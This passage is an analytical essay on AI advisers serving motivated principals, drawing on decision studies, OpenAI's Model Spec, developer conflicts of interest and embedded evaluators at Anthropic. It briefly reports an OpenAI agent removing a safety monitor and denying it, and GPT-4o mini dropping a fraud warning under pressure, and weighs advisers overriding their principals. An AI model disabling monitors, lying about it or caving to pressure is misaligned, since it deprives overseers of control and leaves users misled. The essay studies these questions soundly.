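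An AI adviser that looks for bad intent before refusing will find none in Clifford's shipowner, who sincerely wants to reassure the emigrants. To refuse him, it has to judge his plan instead and be fairly sure that the plan is dangerous. It can more easily justify a narrower refusal, declining to write that the ship is sound but helping with everything else. A deceitful owner can get around either kind of refusal by dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces or asking a different AI.

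An adviser that overrides the person it advises will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it judges 100 plans, 30 of them unsafe, and is right about 90% of the safe plans and 90% of the unsafe ones. It will call 34 plans unsafe, and 7 of those will be safe. If only 5 of the 100 are unsafe, it will call about 14 unsafe, and about two-thirds of those will be safe. A shipowner can check a false alarm if the adviser only gives advice, but an adviser that acts on its own may stop a safe ship before he can check.

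How the adviser weighs different harms matters even more. If it treats letting an unsafe ship sail as 100 times as bad as stopping a safe one, it should stop any ship with more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe (1/101). But when 30% of planned voyages are unsafe, even one that this adviser judges safe has a 4.5% chance of being unsafe, so it would stop every ship. If it treats an unsafe voyage as only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to 9%, and it would stop only the ships it judges unsafe. Under this design, someone other than the principal chooses that ratio.

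### What the principal wants

Defenders of intent alignment can argue that an honest adviser already serves the shipowner. He wants his ship to arrive, and if he thought about it calmly, he would want to hear about the rot. An adviser can therefore tell him without needing values of its own.

They can add that overriding people is dangerous while AI systems still make mistakes and sometimes misbehave. In October 2026 OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI also argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models should follow instructions within limits, and not pursue the good of humanity on their own. Training them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society would give OpenAI the power to settle moral questions for everyone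 who used them.

Critics can reply that a motivated principal doesn't want to be told. The shipowner is trying to get rid of his doubts, so an adviser that brings them back is acting against what he wants now, based on its guess about what he would want if he were calmer.

"What the principal wants" is clear enough for an honest owner, whose present wishes match his considered ones. A motivated owner's wishes change once he knows about the risk. The manager in the earlier example did better by denying the risk than by facing it, so an adviser that simply maximised his welfare, as that model measures it, would help him not to know. But he couldn't accept this help if he understood it, because he would then have the risk clearly in mind and his conscience would stop him.

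The adviser could avoid part of the problem by asking him, when he first uses it, whether he wants to hear things he may not like. Many owners would say yes, though only about half of the professionals in Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiment chose to see the evidence before seeing their commission.

An owner may still understand what he is declining and say no. Intent alignment can justify telling the truth to most motivated principals, but not to this one. People who refuse a test for Huntington's disease make a similar choice, and doctors generally respect it. But that test mainly concerns the patient's own life, whereas the survey concerns the passengers' lives. Their safety is the reason to tell him anyway, and it has to count whether or not he wants it to. An adviser could act on that reason without overriding him, by mentioning any serious danger to other people once, whatever its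 principal prefers, and leaving the decision to him.

### Testing advisers that push back

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that began inside the British government, tested whether AI advice reduces common errors of judgment. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States, divided into four groups. The first group had no AI, and the second could click to consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third had to message the chatbot before answering and saw its advice by default. The fourth did the same with a version that encouraged them to reflect instead of giving answers.

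In the scenario closest to the shipowner's, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a better room became available free. Some had already paid $300 for the hotel and others only a $30 deposit, and neither sum was refundable. The free room was the better choice either way, but people who had paid more were more likely to keep the hotel. Showing people advice reduced this effect and two others:

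| Bias | How BIT measured it | No AI | Advice shown by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Extra people who kept the hotel after paying $300 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra people who chose the less reliable taxi route after one unlucky trip on the better one | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Shift in the median guess at daily US births after seeing a large random number | 24,000 | 2,000 |

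Neither the optional chatbot nor the reflective one clearly reduced the sunk-cost effect. This somewhat supports volunteering advice and giving it directly.

Direct advice can also mislead. In another scenario, people chose between magazine subscriptions, and some saw a poor-value "decoy" that made the expensive bundle look like a bargain. The decoy influenced people who saw the chatbot's advice, but it didn't make people without AI more likely to choose the bundle. In BIT's own trials, the chatbot could identify the decoy and then recommend the bundle as the most logical choice.

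The benefits did not last. Once BIT took the chatbot away, people who had used it did no better on similar problems. The benefits may also be somewhat exaggerated, since about 94% of those without AI finished the study attentively, compared with 70% of those shown advice, and the people who stayed may have been more willing to listen. The study also did not test people with a personal stake in the answers.

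An investor who badly wants to put money into a fraudulent scheme is closer to a motivated principal. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) ran 3,360 scripted conversations with seven AI systems about twelve investments, some sound, some risky and some fraudulent. Half of the scripts began with a neutral request for an assessment, and half with an investor who was already enthusiastic. The investor then pressed the adviser to agree.

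The AI systems warned enthusiastic investors about frauds no less strongly than neutral ones, with average scores of 4.64 and 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 5. None of the systems endorsed a fraud in its first reply, while 13–14% of the people who played the same role did. Under pressure, people reported dropping their warnings in 16–26% of cases, compared with at most 8% for the AI systems. The 1,201 people were members of the public, so professional advisers might have done better.

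The systems behind these averages differed widely. When the investor pushed back, warnings from GPT-4o mini, a small, old OpenAI model, lost about half their strength. In one conversation it dropped its warning and gave him a checklist for going ahead. Claude's and Gemini's warnings became slightly stronger.

Most systems also gave weaker initial warnings when the promised returns were implausible but not impossible. According to Kunda, people can most easily persuade themselves in these cases, so the warnings were weaker where a motivated investor most needed them. The systems hardly warned about ordinary index and bond funds, but they endorsed them only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people. An investor whose adviser is reluctant to endorse even ordinary funds has a better excuse for ignoring its advice when it is right.

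The investor was scripted, so the study shows that most of the systems held firm, but it doesn't show that anyone would have listened. He was also the person the fraud would hurt. A shipowner who ignores a warning risks much less himself, because most of the danger falls on other people.

### How OpenAI ranks intent, honesty and harm

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised it around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation. It describes the revision as part of its work on value alignment, but requiring a model to stay faithful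 to human intent is closer to what Christiano defined as intent alignment.

Certain limits on harm still outrank what a user wants. OpenAI explained in March that users cannot remove the rules against contributing to catastrophes, direct physical harm or lawbreaking. Users can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version of the spec with the previous one and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

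The Spec mostly has the model volunteer contrary evidence and refuse seriously harmful requests. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and can raise these when appropriate. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will choose "as a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz summarizes this as warning people who are being foolish and then letting them be foolish.

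Under the October version, users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not take one unasked because they seem likely to welcome it. The shipowner should get a balanced answer if he merely sounds hopeful, but he can have the best case for sailing if he asks for it, unless the danger is clear enough to trigger one of the firm limits. OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps such a shift "transparent and legible". The person who gave the instruction knows about the shift, but a colleague who reads the resulting memo may not.

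In an example from OpenAI's March explanation, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. A good reply supplies the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. This is reasonable for a legal product, and few people would keep using an adviser that lectured them. But much of the work behind the tobacco companies' long denial, such as drafting advertisements and planning research programmes, would have looked as ordinary as a business plan.

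Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. He also regrets that users can now override the rule about controlling the side effects of the model's actions. Harm to outsiders is often a side effect. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### The developer's own interests

The company that writes an adviser's rules has interests too. OpenAI lists maintaining its "license to operate" among the three goals behind the Spec. It also promises not to optimise answers for revenue, and not to use behind-the-scenes instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products. These promises matter especially when the question is about OpenAI. If its executives ask one of its models whether the next one is safe to release, OpenAI has already shaped how willing that model is to disagree.

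AI developers have a lot to gain from believing that their course is safe. This is a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense, and it implies nothing about what any of them thinks.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, says he was himself guilty of motivated reasoning. In an open letter of October 2026, headlined "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", Bengio (2026) writes that he long played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue the work he loved. He says the heads of AI companies face pressure from shareholders, profits and the race they believe they are in, and that they have often spoken of the danger without doing enough about it. He rejects the argument that they must race to stop China from getting there first, and each company's argument that only it would use the technology morally.

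According to Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, the companies admit that the risks could be catastrophic but say they are locked in a race. His letter adds that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the Council speeches very similar to his own. The dispute is therefore over the companies' belief that carrying on is better than stopping while rivals continue. That belief may be honest, and it may be correct, but it is worth checking because it also suits the companies.

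People inside the companies also disagree. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, key staff who stayed publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Their warning carries some weight because it could damage their employer. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026), another former member of Anthropic's safety team, argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. That could happen without motivated belief, since a company that saw the danger clearly might still fear falling behind.

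Bengio has interests of his own. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI. In his letter, he mentions more than $200 million in government funding for its work and appeals for people to join the effort. His advice could also backfire, because if the doubters leave, the optimists will make more of the decisions. Bengio accepts that people who stay have information and resources that the public lacks.

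### Evaluators inside the companies

One test for motivated belief is whether disinterested people with the same information reach the same conclusion, but outsiders rarely have the same information as an AI company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

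Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Evaluators who work inside a company could look for evidence that outsiders almost never see. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can watch models during training, follow the company's decisions and talk directly to employees. They could therefore check whether the company repeats safety tests more often when the results are alarming than when they are reassuring.

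Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Benton's move from Anthropic to METR illustrates this closeness, although a former insider who left to hold companies to account may also know where to look for problems. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, a few minutes of friendly conversation made no clear difference to agents' bias, but this is weak evidence about the effect of long friendships.

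Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But in announcing its partnership with Accenture, it also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models while also helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which raises a worry similar to the one about Arthur Andersen's mix of auditing and consulting.

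Gyges quotes Amodei comparing embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their power, because a bank cannot send its regulator away. An evaluator can volunteer contrary evidence to the public, but the company still decides whether to release the model. A company can also easily change promises it makes to itself. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed its earlier pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks.
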